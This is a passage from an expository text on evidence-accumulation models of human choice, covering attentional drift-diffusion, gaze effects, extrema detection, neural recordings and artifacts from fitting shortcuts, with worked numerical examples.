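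People took 3.71 seconds on average in the high-value condition and 3.96 seconds in the other condition. Adding 3 dollars to the expected payout of both lotteries sped people up about as much as widening the gap between the lotteries by 1.08 dollars. This is strong evidence against a model in which the flow cost is fixed and nothing else depends on overall value.

This result is weaker evidence for discounting. The experimenters paid out one randomly chosen trial and made everyone wait half an hour afterwards, so hurrying brought the reward only seconds closer. At an interest rate of 20% a year, delaying 3 dollars by one second costs about two millionths of a cent. Steverson and colleagues accept that the rate must be quite different from ordinary discounting and borrow only its mathematical form. The theory also predicts less consistent choices in the high-value condition. They found no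 such change, but with only four repetitions of each choice per block, they could have missed one.

These results are all compatible with accumulation to a boundary, since defenders of the diffusion model, including Ratcliff, can let the variability of the evidence grow with the size of the stimulus. But the results do rule out a model in which overall value has no effect.

### Where people look

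The gaze-dependent model that fitted Krajbich's snack data best is called the attentional drift-diffusion model. In the formulation used by Liu, Fengler and colleagues (2025), in *Time-Averaged Drift Approximations are Inconsistent for Inference in Drift Diffusion Models*, the drift is

δ = k(v_x - ηv_y) while the person looks at x, and

δ = k(ηv_x - v_y) while the person looks at y.

The constant k again converts value into drift. The parameter η, which lies between 0 and 1, is the weight given to the value of the unattended option. If η is 1, gaze makes no difference. Krajbich estimated η at 0.3, so a snack counted for 30% of its value while the student wasn't looking at it.

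Suppose snack x is worth 4 and snack y is worth 5. If the person looks at each for half the time, the drift averages 0.65k towards y. If they look at x for 70% of the time, it averages 0.61k towards x, even though x is worth less.

The model also explains part of the effect of overall value. When two snacks are worth 5 each, the tally drifts at 3.5k towards whichever one the person is looking at. When they are worth 1 each, it drifts at only 0.7k. The larger swings tend to carry the tally to a boundary sooner. The zero point of the rating scale therefore matters in this model, whereas it doesn't when drift depends only on value differences. Looking at a snack with a negative value pushes the tally away from it.

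A correlation between gaze and choice could also arise because people look longer at what they already prefer. Armel, Beaumel and Rangel tested this in 2008 by controlling how long each option was shown. People were somewhat more likely to choose the option they saw for longer, so looking does have some influence on choice, though the correlation may overstate it.

### Can biased looking be optimal?

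In the uncertain-difference model, attention makes a signal more precise without making the option seem better, and it is best to attend to the options equally from the start. The attentional model instead discounts unattended options, and someone who did this would sometimes choose worse snacks just because of where they looked.

Two later accounts treat gaze as a way of gathering information. In the models of Callaway, Rangel and Griffiths (2021) and of Jang, Sharma and Drugowitsch (2021), the person learns more about the option they are looking at, combines the evidence with a prior by Bayes' rule, and incurs a penalty for moving their gaze. The penalty gives them a reason not to divide their attention perfectly evenly. Callaway and colleagues' model also predicts where people look next. With three options, for example, they should look mostly at those that seem good but whose values are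 still uncertain.

A person's prior can lead them to prefer the option they have looked at for longer. Suppose two snacks are both worth 2, but the person expects snacks to be worth 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. They look at one snack for four seconds and the other for one second. Each second gives them a reading of the value of the snack they are looking at, with noise of standard deviation 1, and no information about the other. On average, they will estimate the first at 1.6 and the second at 1.0, because the less they know about a snack, the closer their estimate stays to the prior. If they had correctly expected snacks to be worth 2, they would on average have estimated both at 2, and looking at one for longer would not have made them favour it.

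So the bias is optimal given the person's beliefs, but those beliefs have to be too pessimistic about the snacks in the experiment. Experimenters could test this explanation by teaching people that everything on offer is good, which should shrink the bias if it comes from the prior, but not if η is a fixed feature of how people compare options.

### The danger of averaging over gaze

Fitting the attentional model takes a lot of computation because each trial has its own sequence of glances. Many researchers therefore replace the changing drift with its average over the trial, based on the share of time spent looking at each option. Liu and colleagues prove that this shortcut can give the wrong answer however much data there is.

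In the simplest example, there is a single boundary at 1 and a noise of 1, and the drift is μ for the first half second and zero afterwards. For an answer after that point, the averaged model fits best with μ = 2, the drift needed to carry the tally to 1 in half a second without noise, although noise may have contributed most of the movement. Answers within the first half second are best fit by even larger values, so the estimate is above 2 whatever the true drift. With a true drift of 1 and 10,000 simulated answers, the averaged model gave an estimate of 2.61, while the correct calculation gave 0.996.

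In the attentional model, the shortcut makes the estimate of η too low and so exaggerates the influence of gaze. When the true η is below about 0.2, the estimate can be negative. Krajbich's estimate of 0.3 came from simulating the full model, so it doesn't have this error, but estimates from later studies that used the shortcut may have it.

The error also depends on the boundary and on the spread of the ratings, so comparing groups is risky. Liu and colleagues simulated two groups with η at 0.30 and 0.35, where the first group's ratings varied more. In 69 of 200 simulated studies, the shortcut led to the false conclusion that η was higher in the first group. The correct method never led to that conclusion. In another simulation, the groups differed in boundary and slightly in η. The correct method detected the difference in η in 72 of 200 studies, and the shortcut in 2. A researcher using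 the shortcut might therefore mistake a difference in caution for one in attention, or miss a real difference in attention.

### Could people decide without accumulating evidence?

The attentional models still assume that people add up evidence over time. But someone could instead wait for a single striking piece of evidence and forget everything else, a strategy called extrema detection.

Suppose a viewer receives a new sample of evidence every tenth of a second. With a drift of 1 and noise of 1, each sample has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of about 0.32. The viewer answers as soon as one sample is above 0.6 or below -0.6.

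| Drift | Accuracy | Mean decision time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 0.92 |
| 1 | 81% | 1.42 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 1.64 |
| 0 | 50% | 1.73 |

This viewer is slower and less accurate on harder problems. Raising the threshold to 0.8 produces a speed-accuracy trade-off. At a drift of 1, accuracy rises to 86% and the mean response time rises to 6.4 seconds. The viewer's response times also have a long tail of slow answers, although it never adds two samples together.

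Stine, Zylberberg and colleagues showed in 2020 that strategies that don't accumulate evidence can produce several accepted signs of accumulation, and that an accumulation model can fit data from simulated viewers who don't accumulate. A good fit to choices and response times is therefore not enough to establish that a viewer accumulates evidence.

Accumulation makes much better use of the evidence. With a drift of 1, a viewer who adds up the samples can be right 81% of the time after about 0.45 seconds on average, instead of 1.42 seconds. But an experimenter can't observe the noise directly, so a viewer with clear evidence and a poor strategy may look like one with noisy evidence and a good strategy.

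To test whether a person accumulates evidence or waits for one extreme sample, researchers can have them answer freely in some trials and watch for a fixed time in others. The noise should be the same in both. As in the urgency-gating example, a viewer with perfect memory would be right 84% of the time after one second and 98% after four. A viewer who waits for an extreme sample, and guesses if none appears, would be right about 66% of the time after one second and 79% after four.

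Measuring non-decision time separately, for instance by asking people to answer as fast as they can, also helps distinguish extrema detection from accumulation. Extrema detection predicts answers at a constant rate as soon as deliberation begins, whereas accumulation takes time to reach the boundary. If non-decision time is free to vary in the fit, it can hide this difference.

Stine and colleagues used their findings about this mimicry to design a motion task that distinguishes the strategies. They ruled out a strategy without accumulation for every participant and confirmed prolonged accumulation in all but one. Winkel and colleagues found that early motion influences later answers, which also suggests accumulation, since a viewer who discards weak samples should be unaffected by them. Accumulation is harder to test in snack choices because the experimenter can't control or record the evidence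 that comes to mind.

### What neural recordings add

Recordings from monkeys' brains offer a more direct view, but averages over many trials are ambiguous. If a cell's firing rate jumps from 10 to 40 spikes per second at a random moment within the first second, its average over trials rises smoothly even though the rate jumps on every trial. In 2015, Latimer and colleagues argued that the firing rates of many cells in the lateral intraparietal area, a region researchers often link to accumulation, behave more like these sudden jumps than like a gradual climb.

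Steinemann and colleagues (2024) later recorded many cells at once in the same area while monkeys judged moving dots, which made single decisions easier to observe. On individual trials, a weighted sum of the cells' activity resembled a drifting random walk and helped to predict both the choice and its timing.

The recordings are good evidence that something like the tally exists in the brain during a well-practised perceptual task, but they don't establish that the recorded area computes the decision. In a 2016 study, Katz and colleagues silenced the area, and the monkeys' judgments of motion barely changed. The recordings also don't show whether reaching the boundary is worth the time it takes.

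### False signs of adaptive control

*Phantom controllers* (Ritz, Frömer and Shenhav, 2025), the preprint version of a study of choices under time limits, shows in detail how a model that leaves something out can make people appear to adjust their caution when they don't.

Vassena and colleagues gave people 750 milliseconds to choose between two pairs of images with learned money values. They fitted a model with a constant boundary for each level of difficulty, and the fitted boundaries were lower for harder choices. They concluded that people notice when two options are similar and decide on less evidence so as not to miss the deadline. This looks like a sensible trade-off, because lower boundaries are also optimal for very hard problems in the known-difference model.

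But a boundary that falls in the same way on every trial can make people appear to use a lower boundary for harder choices. Suppose it falls in a straight line from 1.5 to zero over 0.75 seconds. Ignoring noise, a tally with a drift of 4 meets the boundary after 0.25 seconds, at a height of 1, and a tally with a drift of 1 meets it after 0.5 seconds, at a height of 0.5. A researcher who assumed constant boundaries would conclude that people had halved the boundary for the harder choice, although they used the same falling boundary for both.

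The original analysis also measured difficulty by how close the pairs' average values were, but people gave the more valuable image in a pair about four or five times as much weight as the other. If one pair has images worth 90 and 10 and the other has two images worth 50, the averages are equal, so the analysis would count this as a very hard choice. With a weight of four fifths on the better image, however, the first pair is worth 74 and the second 50. Such errors also mixed up the effects of difficulty and overall value.

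When Ritz and colleagues corrected these problems, hard choices no longer had a lower boundary and, if anything, had a slightly higher one. Better options still seemed to lower the boundary. To test whether this meant people were controlling the boundary, the researchers simulated a leaky competing accumulator whose thresholds fell at the same rate on every trial. When they fitted diffusion models to the simulated choices, the estimated boundaries falsely appeared to depend on both difficulty and overall value.

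In the second of these results, the required lead, D = 2h - S, falls because both accumulators are more active. This can happen without the person weighing anything, so the result may not be a response to opportunity cost, in which people give up sooner because they have more to lose by waiting. The same caution applies to Pirrone and colleagues' dot arrays, where a fitted boundary also fell as the number of dots grew.

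### Does drift measure speed?

Researchers often describe a person's drift rate as their speed of processing. Weigard, Molloy and colleagues (2026) tested this description with a race model in *The diffusion model's drift rate parameter primarily reflects efficiency, rather than speed*. The average of the two accumulators' rates measures how fast evidence builds up overall, while the difference between the rates measures how efficiently the person collects evidence for the right answer rather than the wrong one.

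Researchers fitted both models to data from memory tasks done by about 1,100 young adults and over 9,000 children, and from a task in which 226 people judged numbers of symbols. Across people, drift correlated with efficiency at 0.59 to 0.89 and with overall speed at 0.14 to 0.35. Efficiency also predicted general cognitive ability. In the harder memory task, it explained about a fifth of the variation in that ability, while speed explained less than 1%.

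If the race model describes the tasks correctly, this shows that the usual name for drift is misleading, though it is not a fault in the diffusion model. Weigard and colleagues support the race model by citing its close fit to the data, but the link between drift and efficiency was weakest in the number task.

Whether a model accumulates evidence for each answer separately or only the difference between them also matters when studying how people respond to costs and rewards. Suppose a bonus makes someone more alert, so that evidence for the right answer builds up at a rate of 4 per second instead of 3, and evidence for the wrong answer at 2 instead of 1. If the threshold is 6 and the rates are steady, the right answer takes 1.5 seconds instead of 2. The difference between the rates is still 2, so a diffusion model whose drift depends only on that difference could fit the faster answer only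 with a lower boundary or a shorter non-decision time. An analyst might then conclude that the bonus had made the person less careful, when it had only sped up both accumulators.
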